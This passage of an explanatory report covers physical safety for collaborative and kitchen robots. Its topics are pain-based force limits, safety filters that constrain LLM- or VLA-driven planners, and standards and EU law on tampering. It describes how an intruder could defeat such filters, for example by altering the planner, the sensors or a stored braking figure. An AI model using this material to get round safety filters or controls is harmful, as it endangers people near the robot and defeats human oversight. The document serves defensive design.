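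A sensor in a joint measures torque, which is force multiplied by distance from the joint, so the same threshold allows different forces at different points along the arm. Bricher and Müller set their robot to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. That threshold allows 40 newtons half a metre from the joint and 100 newtons at 20 centimetres. The robot could therefore squeeze a person much harder near its elbow than at its gripper before stopping.

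The limits distinguish two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the person's body can move away after the blow. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps it against something solid, as the die-casting robot trapped its operator against the steel pole in 1984. A hand on a chopping board is already against a solid surface, so a robot pressing down on it would trap it. The force in quasi-static contact depends on how hard the motors push and can last indefinitely. Stopping the arm may not end the pressure. ISO has separate requirements for preventing trapping and for moving an unpowered robot by hand.

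OSHA adds that robots should not touch the face, temples or throat. For other parts of the body, a qualified person should measure the force and pressure of each expected contact and compare them with the limits. This is practical for a factory arm with a known task, but nobody could do it for every object a robot might handle in a kitchen.

### How researchers measured pain

Most limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional when Behrens, Pliske and colleagues began the work reported in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022). The force limits came from a survey of earlier literature, and the pressure limits came from a German study of 100 people. To replace these limits, the team pressed on or struck 112 volunteers of working age until it hurt slightly. They tested 28 places on the body, from the forehead to the calf, but left out the muscle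 at the side of the neck because their medical advisers thought an impact there could damage nerves.

In the trapping tests, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the skin at one millimetre per second. The volunteer pressed a switch at the first hint of pain, and the probe sprang back. In the impact tests, the researchers released a pendulum weighing 16.5 or 6.5 kilograms, raising its speed by 0.05 metres per second each time (0.01 for the head) until the volunteer said "stop". The true threshold lay between the last two blows, so they took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. The two probes were a foam disc 30 millimetres across and a piece of aluminium with rounded edges and a face 14 millimetres square.

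Sensitivity varied greatly across the body. For the foam disc, Behrens and colleagues propose a trapping limit of 40 newtons on the jaw muscle and 150 on the back of the hand. People tolerated brief blows better than sustained squeezing, and the impact limits were on average 1.8 times the trapping limits for the disc and 2.8 times for the metal probe. Nobody was injured. From a few other studies, the team estimates that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain.

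These limits do not guarantee painless contact, although OSHA describes the earlier ones as intended to avoid pain. Each is the 75th percentile of the group's pain thresholds, so three quarters of the group would already feel pain at the limit. Behrens and colleagues describe the share of people who feel pain at a force *y* as

*F*(*y*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ln *y* − β<sub>0</sub> − β<sub>1</sub>*x*) / α]),

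where *x* is the proportion of men in the group and the other symbols are numbers fitted to each body part. They assumed that 70% of workers are men. For the bone of the upper arm, when the disc traps it, β<sub>0</sub> is 3.72, β<sub>1</sub> is 0.36 and α is 0.25, which gives the proposed limit of 70 newtons. Putting that force back into the formula shows that it would hurt about 89% of women and 66% of men. For a group consisting only of women, the same percentile would be about 54 newtons.

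The study combined results for the left and right hands and found that thresholds differed between men and women at 14 of 24 locations. One of these, the chest muscle, shouldn't count, because it was tested only on men. At the other 13, men generally had higher thresholds. The samples were too small to establish whether the sexes differ at the remaining locations. The evidence for the metal probe's trapping limits is weaker still, since it comes from just eleven people.

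### Disagreement with the Korean studies

Three studies from Kyung Hee University in South Korea provide a partial check, though all tested only men. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), Park, Han and colleagues pressed a small metal block against 15 places on 90 men aged 20 to 50. Average pain thresholds ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre over a nerve in the arm to 196 on the back of the hand. The tests left dents, redness and a few scratches, which were all gone by the next day.

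Behrens and colleagues compared these pressures with those of their eleven-person group and found reasonable agreement, with differences in both directions. Their results disagreed with the German study behind the ISO pressure limits, which gave a 90th-percentile pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre for the abdominal muscle, against 49 in the smaller group. Behrens and colleagues point out that the German team had measured a force of only 36 newtons there, about a tenth of what such a pressure would imply. Eleven people are too few to establish the right figure, but a discrepancy this large suggests that some ISO pressure limits are too high.

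The figures for impacts also disagree widely. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a pendulum of about 13 kilograms at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. They used a smooth cylinder for some blows and a wedge with a rounded edge for others. All the figures below are 75th percentiles or limits that correspond to them.

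| Source of the limit | Upper arm | Thigh |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 | 300 N | 440 N |
| Han and colleagues, cylinder | 272 N | 311 N |
| Han and colleagues, wedge | 168 N | 255 N |
| Behrens and colleagues, foam disc | 115 N | 204 N |

The sharper shape hurt at a lower force. Han and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Behrens's mainly to the size of the contact area and to the fact that their volunteers could move freely, while Behrens's were strapped in place. Sex explains only a small part of the gap. In Behrens's model, an all-male group would raise the limit for the upper arm from 115 to about 134 newtons. The ISO figures are higher partly because they draw on research into injury as well as pain. For a home robot, where nobody has agreed to be hit, it is sensible to use the lowest figure until researchers explain the differences.

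By contrast, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022), suggests setting limits by maximum bearable pain so that robots can work faster. In the experiment, the researchers squeezed 29 places on 40 men in their twenties until the men could bear no more. Lasting pain and bruises were rare and minor. For most of the body, the proposal would raise the permitted force well above ISO's limit. At the pelvic bone, however, ISO already allows 180 newtons, which is more than most of the men could bear, since only a quarter could bear more than about 178.

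The proposal is poorly suited to homes, though it might be defensible for an accident that a fit young worker has once in a career. In Park's study, men under 30 felt pain at lower pressures than older men did, so an elderly owner might notice a squeeze later than the volunteers. Han and colleagues note that age also affects how easily skin is damaged. Someone with fragile skin and dull sensation could be injured before feeling much pain. None of these studies included children or anyone past working age.

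### From force to speed

An integrator needs to know how fast a robot can move without exceeding a limit on force. Behrens and colleagues used a simple model in which the body acts as a spring. A moving part of mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². If it stops after compressing tissue of stiffness *k* by a distance *x*, all that energy is in the spring, so ½*mv*² = ½*kx*². The greatest force is *kx*, which gives

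*F* = *v*√(*mk*).

For the heavier pendulum, an illustrative stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a speed of 0.25 metres per second,

*F* = 0.25 × √(16.5 × 25,000) ≈ 160 newtons.

A factory robot may move at this speed while a person within its reach teaches it, yet the blow exceeds Behrens's limit of 115 newtons for the upper arm by about 40%. It is about half of ISO's limit of 300 newtons. Behrens's limit would allow the same mass to move at no more than 0.18 metres per second, while ISO's would allow 0.47, more than twice as fast.

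Halving the speed halves the force, but halving the mass reduces it by only 29%. The lighter pendulum of 6.5 kilograms would produce about 101 newtons at the same speed. The force is also lower when the struck body part is free to move, because *m* then becomes *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/(*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>), where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the robot part and the body part. The 16.5-kilogram pendulum would strike an arm resting on a worktop with 160 newtons, but a 3-kilogram arm that is free to swing away with only about 63.

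Real tissue absorbs energy and stiffens as it compresses, but the model ignores both effects. Behrens and colleagues call the model a considerable simplification, although other researchers have found that it estimates peak force well. It is good enough for choosing a first speed limit, which should then be checked with a measuring device.

### Blades, hot pans and poison

The force limits apply to blunt and slightly sharp surfaces, and Behrens and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp ones on a robot that may touch people. This is because a sharp edge turns even a small force into a high pressure. If a centimetre of a knife's edge touches the skin and the edge is a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the contact area is 0.001 square centimetres. A push of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, then produces a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, about 30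 times the highest trapping limit in the study. Slowing the arm or weakening its motors further would not help much, since the robot must be able to push with 5 newtons to slice an apple.

Neither method covers the owner's request, because she is too close for separation monitoring and the knife is too sharp for force limiting. The robot can still apply the first of the three steps by putting the apple in an enclosed slicer beside her or cutting it with an open blade somewhere she can't reach. A protective stop can't replace this step, because she could still cut herself by leaning against the stationary knife.

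None of these limits covers what the robot is carrying. A robot can tip a pan of hot oil while moving slowly enough to meet every limit, and it can set a dish towel down gently on a lit burner. If someone has altered the planner to serve coffee in a cup that held bleach, the arm can deliver it slowly, at a safe distance from the person's body and without touching them. Preventing this would require a check on the plan or on the cup's contents.

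## Proofs that a robot cannot leave its limits

Control engineers can prove that a robot will keep to some limits on speed and distance, whatever its planner requests. They place a safety filter, a program small enough to check thoroughly, between the planner and the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the filter receives the requested motion and the current state of the machine. It passes on a safe request unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a similar safe motion or a prepared manoeuvre such as a full stop. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it still holds if the manufacturer or an intruder installs a new language model.

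A filter of this kind saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. He passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The filter calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

The approach works because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then confirms that they are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts them instead. The result is correct no matter who wrote the fast program. Similarly, a robot's filter can check that the robot will still be able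 to stop after a movement, even though it usually can't determine whether the movement is a good way to make lunch.

### The highest safe speed

A rule about distance alone isn't enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states that currently break no rule, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that looks harmless can make a later failure unavoidable.

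Suppose the kitchen robot's tool is approaching a forbidden boundary 1.0 metre away. It must stay 0.5 metres clear and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed *v* it needs *v*²/(2 × 2) metres to stop, and this must fit into the distance *d* minus the clearance, so

*v* ≤ √(2 × 2 × (*d* − 0.5)).

| Distance to the boundary | Highest safe speed | Effect on a request for 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
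| 1.5 m | 2.00 m/s | Passed on unchanged |
| 1.0 m | 1.41 m/s | Cut to 1.41 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.63 m/s | Cut to 0.63 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Refused |

A tool moving at 1.41 metres per second when it is 1.0 metre away must start braking immediately. It slows to 0.63 metres per second at 0.6 metres and stops at 0.5 metres. Real filters must also allow for delay. If this one checks the tool 20 times a second, the tool may travel for another twentieth of a second before it brakes, which lowers the speed limit at 1.0 metre to about 1.32 metres per second.

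### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a number *h*, calculated from the robot's state, that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the tool, a suitable choice is

*h* = (*d* − 0.5) − *v*²/4,

which is the distance that would be left over if it braked fully from now on. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that keeps a robot inside the set:

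d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, with γ a positive constant. The margin may then shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it can't shrink at all. If the condition always holds, *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e<sup>−γ*t*</sup>, which is never negative if the robot starts inside the set. The tool can always meet the condition, because full braking keeps *h* constant.

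The proof does not depend on what the planner requests, so it covers malicious requests as well as foolish ones. The filter selects the permitted motion closest to the request. Suppose the tool is 1.0 metre away and moving at 1.0 metre per second, so that *h* is 0.25, and an intruder requests the greatest possible acceleration. With γ = 5 per second, the filter limits acceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared. With a more cautious γ = 2 per second, it makes the tool brake at 1 metre per second squared.

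Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics to Nagumo's work in the 1940s, which restricted motion only at the edge of the set. The newer condition applies throughout the set, and if noise pushes a machine slightly outside, the same rule steers it back. The tool in the example couldn't recover this way, because it would have to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. A designer should therefore set the filter's braking limit below what the real brakes can achieve.

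### Simplex and reachability analysis

The Simplex architecture switches between two controllers instead of adjusting the request. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple backup before the machine leaves the region the backup can manage. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller is meant to stay within the limits of a second controller based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years.

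A kitchen robot's backup could be to stop completely. The filter simulates the planner's next movement followed by the stop. If the whole sequence stays within the limits, the robot makes the movement. If not, it carries out the stop that the filter approved one step earlier, so it always has a stop that has already been checked.

Backup-based filters are cautious. They judge the backup manoeuvre, so they can interrupt a movement that would have been safe (Kim, Menon and colleagues, *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, 2026). One of the three methods the paper compares reduces this problem by looking for the latest moment at which the robot could still switch to the backup. Hobbs and colleagues say that abrupt switching can also wear out motors, and they regard barrier functions as smoother. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026)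 reports rapid back-and-forth corrections in barrier-function filters too, and describes Simplex as better suited to machines with little computing power.

A simulation predicts a single motion, but a real arm never moves exactly as predicted. Reachability analysis calculates a region containing every position the robot could reach, given limits on the errors. If that region doesn't touch an obstacle, the robot won't either. Kim and colleagues note that the full calculation is too slow to run in real time for complex machines, so practical systems use larger, simpler regions that are quicker to compute.

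The same method can cover people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) presents SARA shield, a system that calculates the space that both the robot and the person could occupy, then limits the energy of any possible contact. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes one setting in which the robot stops before a collision and another, for tasks such as handing over an object, in which it slows to 5 millimetres per second before it touches anyone.

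### Failure rates with and without a filter

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh et al., 2025) describes a safety filter for small wheeled robots steered by GPT-4o. The filter adjusted any plan whose reachable region touched an obstacle, and if it couldn't do so in time, it fell back on the previous safe plan. The paper reports no collisions in simulations with three or five obstacles, and a real model car also reached its target safely. But it gives no collision rate for GPT-4o without the filter, so the results don't show how many collisions the filter prevented.

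Agarwal (2026) makes that comparison for a robot arm in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. The arm ran the vision-language-action model π<sub>0.5</sub> and had to complete tasks without disturbing a nearby object. A barrier-function filter constrained the gripper, wrist and forearm.

| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: object disturbed by more than 1 mm | 65.6% | 27.3% |
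| Simulation: object disturbed, with recorded contact | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Simulation: task done without disturbing the object | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Real arm: touched the object | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs |
| Real arm: completed the task | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

The sample for the real arm is small, but if the runs were independent and the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

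The proof does not rule out a collision rate of 27% because it assumes a stationary object and exact measurements, whereas in most of the simulated tests the object moved and the filter estimated its position from camera images. In the test where the object moved furthest from its starting point, giving the filter the object's exact shape and position instead of camera estimates lowered the collision rate only from 22.4% to 18.4%. The filter also did not protect the elbow and upper arm, and its calculations only approximated the arm's motion.

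More worryingly, if the filter found no permitted motion, it carried out the model's original command, which returned control to the untrusted software. A filter meant to withstand tampering should stop the arm instead, provided that stopping is safe.

*VLPSA* (2026) tested a filter for the whole arm, again in simulation. In one group of tasks, the filter nearly doubled the share of tasks that the robot completed safely, though the robot completed fewer tasks overall. Much of the benefit disappeared when the filter didn't account for the object in the gripper, which in a kitchen may be a knife.

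### When the assumptions fail

If a sensor always reads 0.2 metres too far, the filter in the braking example will stop the tool 0.3 metres from the boundary instead of 0.5. A designer who knows the largest likely error can add it to the clearance, but an intruder may introduce a much larger one. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, describe a filter that works out every state consistent with the readings if up to a given number of sensors are false, and permits only motions that are safe in all of those states. Suppose one sensor puts the boundary 1.0 metre away, another puts it at 0.6, and at most one is false. The filter would limit the tool to 0.63 metres per second, so the intruder could slow the robot but couldn't make it unsafe. The method worked on a real drone. It fails if the intruder controls more sensors than the designer allowed for, and Tan and colleagues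 acknowledge that some attacks leave no action that is certain to be safe. In those cases, their drone switches to a zero-speed command.

The model of motion has to cover people as well as the robot. The tool takes 0.7 seconds to stop from 1.41 metres per second. If the boundary were the owner's hand, approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the hand would move 1.1 metres in that time, more than twice the clearance. SARA shield therefore assumes a maximum speed for each part of the body. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces that worst case with a statistical prediction of where the person will be, which is correct with a stated probability rather than with certainty.

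A proof can allow for errors in the model of the robot only if somebody has measured them. Hafez and colleagues estimated their robot's behaviour from 600 recorded steps and enlarged the reachable region to cover noise and gaps in the data. Their robot drove around obstacles, but a kitchen robot has to make contact with objects, for example to push a blade through an apple. *VLPSA* notes that in simulation, contact can break the assumption that the arm moves at the speed the filter commands.

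Weak brakes are just as serious. If the tool can brake at only 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, it crosses the 0.5-metre line at 1 metre per second and stops on the forbidden boundary. Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022), in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, explain that braking distance depends on the load, the speed and the arm's pose. They take the worst figures from the manufacturer's tables and calculate the space the arm could sweep through for every combination of braking distances at its joints, including during an uncontrolled stop on the friction brakes, when the arm may leave its planned path. Detecting a worn brake would still require measurements of the arm itself.

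The proof doesn't protect against an intruder who can change the filter. Raising the stored braking figure from 2 to 8 metres per second squared, for example, would double the permitted speed. The filter would then let the tool approach at 2.0 metres per second and begin braking only 0.75 metres from the boundary, which the tool would cross at about 1 metre per second. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and suggests building that part into a separate chip. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, similarly designed the hardware and software together. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian rules go further and require nuclear power plants to keep safety systems completely separate from control systems.

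Even an intact filter gives no protection while it is switched off. One F-16 pilot said that pilots would probably turn their system off if it made a single needless manoeuvre, yet being able to turn it off also helped them trust it. A physical switch on a kitchen robot would let the owner turn the filter off without letting an intruder do so over the internet.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the designer can define the harm geometrically, which isn't possible for a harm such as bleach in a cup. Researchers are trying to learn the boundaries of harms that are harder to define this way from examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets a person state the limit in words, but the filter often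 can't distinguish, from a camera image, an arm touching an obstacle from one passing in front of it.

These filters cover more kinds of harm, but they enforce a boundary produced by a learned model that nobody has fully verified. Agarwal's filter has a simpler form of this weakness because it relies on a vision-language model to choose which object to protect. In six of 624 runs, the model gave a plausible but wrong description, and the filter protected a different object.

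## What standards and laws require against tampering

Safety filters, speed limits and separation distances protect the kitchen robot's owner only while nobody has changed the numbers they depend on. Until recently, machine safety rules contained little about people changing those numbers on purpose. They required designers to make a machine safe in its intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO still describes the scope of ISO 10218 in those terms, with Part 2 covering hazards from intended use and from specified misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee.

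That test suits careless or hurried people because their behaviour is fairly stable. If workers reach under a guard to free jammed parts this year, others will probably do it next year, and the designer can extend the guard. An intruder looks for whatever the designer didn't foresee and tries another route when one is blocked. The worker mainly endangers himself, on one machine, whereas an intruder may be able to alter every robot of the same model from another country.

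Multiplying probabilities to estimate risk also gives the wrong answer when an intruder can make the events coincide. Suppose a fault disables the kitchen robot's scanner for one minute in a million, and the owner's hand is within reach of the knife for one minute in a hundred. If the two are independent, they coincide for one minute in 100 million, or about once in 190 years of continuous running. But an intruder watching through the robot's camera can wait until her hand is within reach and then switch off the scanner.

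### Two short clauses in ISO 10218

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds requirements for cybersecurity, but only to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. The standard therefore covers an intruder who raises a robot's speed limit but not one who copies a factory's production data. In Part 2, clause 5.2.16 covers cybersecurity in the design, and clause 7.5.23 covers it in the instruction handbook. Neither clause is longer than a page in the 223-page document, according to ISO's table of contents.

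The main new duty is to carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment, according to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a member of the ISO committee from the chipmaker Analog Devices. He writes that the standard refers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on the security of safety-related controls, for guidance. That specification relies on IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems. ISO doesn't list either one among the documents that form part of Part 2's requirements, so an integrator can apparently conform to Part 2 without meeting IEC 62443.

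This matters because IEC 62443 is designed for deliberate attacks. Performance levels deal with chance failures, whereas IEC 62443 grades protection by the type of attacker, from somebody who breaks in casually or by accident (level 1) to a skilled group with large resources (level 4). The committee member wanted more emphasis on it, though he thinks the result is good. He also reports that people disagree about whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity at all. One reason to keep the two separate is that ISO took 14 years to replace the 2011 edition, while attackers' methods can change in weeks. But a safety engineer should know which of a robot's hundreds of settings could kill somebody, and a security specialist may not know this.

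ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems*, now a committee draft, will give more detailed advice. It is a technical report, so it can offer guidance but not impose requirements.

National bodies have mostly copied the international text. The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, includes both parts of ISO 10218 in full, according to ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025), and *ISO 10218 Update*, from the testing company Intertek, describes it as having no national deviations. Its cybersecurity clauses are therefore the same as ISO's. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the industry body that publishes the American standard, added a third part for companies that use robots, because ISO's standards don't address users (Robotics 24/7, *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*). Canada was preparing to publish the same ISO material,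 according to van der Hoeven's *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (2025). All these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Access control and separate networks

Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, a chapter of the Danish manufacturer's manual, shows how a manufacturer can act on a risk assessment for a factory arm. The controller has separate passwords for administration, changing the operating mode and changing the safety settings, so someone who learns the operating mode password can't use it to raise a force limit. The robot also logs changes that affect security and ships with its network services switched off.

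ISO 10218 requires a mode selector that can be locked in each position, with a key or a substitute such as an access code. A key protects better against an intruder, who would have to be at the robot to turn it but may be able to enter a code from elsewhere.

According to the manual, the integrator must conduct the threat assessment and divide the installation into trust zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection. Controlled connections called conduits join the zones. Machines on neighbouring networks must not be able to open a connection to the robot. The site also needs physical security, such as door locks and badges. Universal Robots warns that some of the robot's interfaces cannot authenticate or encrypt traffic, so the surrounding network has to protect them.

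In the kitchen robot, the planner, the cameras and the internet connection could form one zone and the safety controller another. The planner could request a movement and read the robot's status, but the conduit between the zones would carry no command that changes a safety setting. The owner would have to press a switch on the robot's body to change one. A physical switch is a stronger restriction than a software rule, since the intruders who used Triton reached safety controllers that were already separate from ordinary control.

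### Signed updates

Intruders may target a robot's updates because they are a legitimate way to rewrite its software. To sign an update, the manufacturer computes a long number, called a hash, from the new program, then uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check the signature but not create one. If anybody changes a single instruction before the update reaches the robot, the hash changes, the signature no longer matches and the robot rejects the update. Unitree's robots accepted altered firmware because this kind of protection failed.

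A signature shows who approved the program and that it has not changed since, but not that the program is safe. It also can't be trusted if somebody has stolen the secret key. The robot should also refuse old versions, because their signatures remain valid even if the programs have flaws that are now publicly known.

### Checksums

Signatures are less suited to settings that somebody on site has to adjust, such as the speed limit for a particular kitchen. A checksum can show whether these settings have changed. For example, a controller might store a speed limit of 1,000 millimetres per second, a stopping time of 300 milliseconds and a minimum distance of 1,150 millimetres. A very crude checksum is the last three digits of their sum, which is 2,450, so the checksum is 450. If somebody changes the stopping time to 100 milliseconds, the sum falls to 2,250 and the checksum to 250. An inspector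 who wrote down 450 last month can tell that something has changed without reading every setting.

In the same example, if the speed limit also rises to 1,200, the sum returns to 2,450 and the checksum to 450, so the check misses the changes. Real checksums mix the data much more thoroughly, so an accidental change is very unlikely to leave them unaltered. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random change in that many would escape it. But a computer can try that many combinations in moments, so a short checksum gives little protection against someone trying to match it. A 256-bit cryptographic hash has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, too many for anyone to search.

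Even a good hash shows only whether the settings have changed since it was recorded. If the installer entered the wrong stopping time on the first day, the hash will still match at every inspection. Software that an intruder controls could also keep displaying the old value, so a separate device should calculate the hash and compare it with a copy that the robot can't alter. A technician can do this in a factory, but an owner at home is unlikely to check a number each month. In a home, it would be better for the safety controller to withhold power from the motors whenever the two values differ.

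### The EU's machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes some of these precautions legal duties from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Under point 1.1.9 of Annex III, "protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any intervention in it, legitimate or not.

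Point 1.2.1 of the European Union's rules, on control systems, extends the older foreseeability test to deliberate attacks. Controls must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. Once a researcher has published a flaw, a manufacturer can hardly argue that an attack through it was unforeseeable. But the rule may not cover a flaw that nobody has found, and "third parties" seems to exclude an owner who orders her own robot to hurt someone.

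The same point requires a log of interventions and of each version of the safety software, available for five years after the upload. The log would give investigators evidence of program changes, which accident records usually lack, but it wouldn't protect the person beside the robot.

The regulation has further rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour or logic that can develop through learning. Their controls must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that performs a safety function must also keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year. The safety filter described earlier could enforce the limit on movement. The limit on the task is much harder to apply to a robot whose maker sells it to do whatever the owner asks. If its defined task is "help in the kitchen",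 slicing, boiling and carrying knives all fall within it. It is also unclear whether a planner counts as self-evolving if it stopped learning before anyone bought the robot.

### The 2026 amendment and the manufacturers' objections

The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 to avoid overlap with its AI Act. The European Commission must now write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into the machinery law, instead of those rules applying to machinery directly. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They will affect systems such as a camera that detects people and triggers a protective stop, an example from *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe. EUROGIP notes that the amendment is meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that its effect will depend on what the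 Commission writes.

The amendment did not postpone the rules on corruption, although manufacturers had asked for that. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) requested that point 1.1.9 and the logging rule apply only from 11 December 2027. Its strongest argument is that the harmonised standards for these requirements, which companies usually follow to show that they comply, were not due until late 2026, weeks before the law applies. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, also describes the delay of one of these standards, prEN 50742 on protection against corruption, as a problem for manufacturers. Without a standard, companies and inspectors may interpret the law differently.

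ISO 10218 doesn't fill that gap. The European edition of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), matches its clauses to the requirements of the 2006 directive, which had no equivalent of point 1.1.9. The ELE Times article leaves open whether the standard already needed a revision to fit the new law.

The manufacturers' argument from cost is weaker. CECIMO puts compliance at more than €1 million for each platform, the basic design shared by a range of machines. Its breakdown adds up to €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million pays for six staff over two years. A company with 6,000 robots on one platform, about as many as Yarbo had, would spend roughly €220 per robot. That is a serious expense for a small firm, but not an absurd one for a machine that can injure people. More importantly, companies would have to do much of this work anyway for the Cyber Resilience Act eleven months later. A postponement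 would save only the extra cost of having two deadlines, which CECIMO's estimate doesn't separate from the cost of security.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the security of products that contain software or connect to other devices. It covers most robots, including those for the home. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, then a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026).

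These duties might not have covered the flaws in Yarbo's lawnmowers, even if they had applied in May, because CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. The Act's broader requirements, which start on 11 December 2027, would matter more in such a case because they oblige manufacturers to manage vulnerabilities. According to CECIMO, this includes keeping an inventory of each digital component's software and validating secure updates. A machine may contain more than 100 such components.

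### What applies in a kitchen

ISO 10218 wouldn't cover the kitchen robot. Both parts exclude consumer products, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, and service robots that the public can access. The standard also leaves out hazards from processing food and from the mobility of an arm on a moving platform. The most detailed rules therefore apply in industrial workplaces, which already have fences and supervisors.

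The EU's machinery law may not cover a cooking robot with Wi-Fi either. The law excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under separate EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, and the robot could well count as one.

| Rules | Apply from | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary; published February 2025 | Excluded |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Covered |
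| Machinery Regulation, corruption and control systems | 20 January 2027 | Uncertain, because of the exclusion for household appliances |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Covered |
| AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Uncertain, for the same reason |

The closest safety standard is ISO 13482, which ISO first published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers robots that carry people, robots that physically assist them, and mobile servant robots, such as the kitchen robot, which travel around and handle objects. It applies the usual method of assessing hazards and reducing risks to people who are not trained workers, including children and elderly people. The standard dates from well before robots used language models to plan, and ISO has since been working on a revision for service robots more generally.

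ISO is also developing 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids. They need separate rules because cutting the power, the simplest safeguard, stops a wheeled robot but may make a two-legged one fall on someone nearby. A two-legged robot therefore needs working software to stop safely, and an intruder could alter that software. The standard was still a working draft in 2025. It is meant for industrial sites, so even once finished it wouldn't settle what a humanoid may do in a home.

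Critics think the rules are falling behind. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that humanoids may start working outside safety cages within 18 months, while the standards for this are far from ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who argues that homes are much harder for robots than factories because of children, pets, clutter and changing light, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in learning systematically from failures. iMerit sells data services to companies that train AI, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis. The comparison with cars is still useful, although it concerns accidents rather than attacks.

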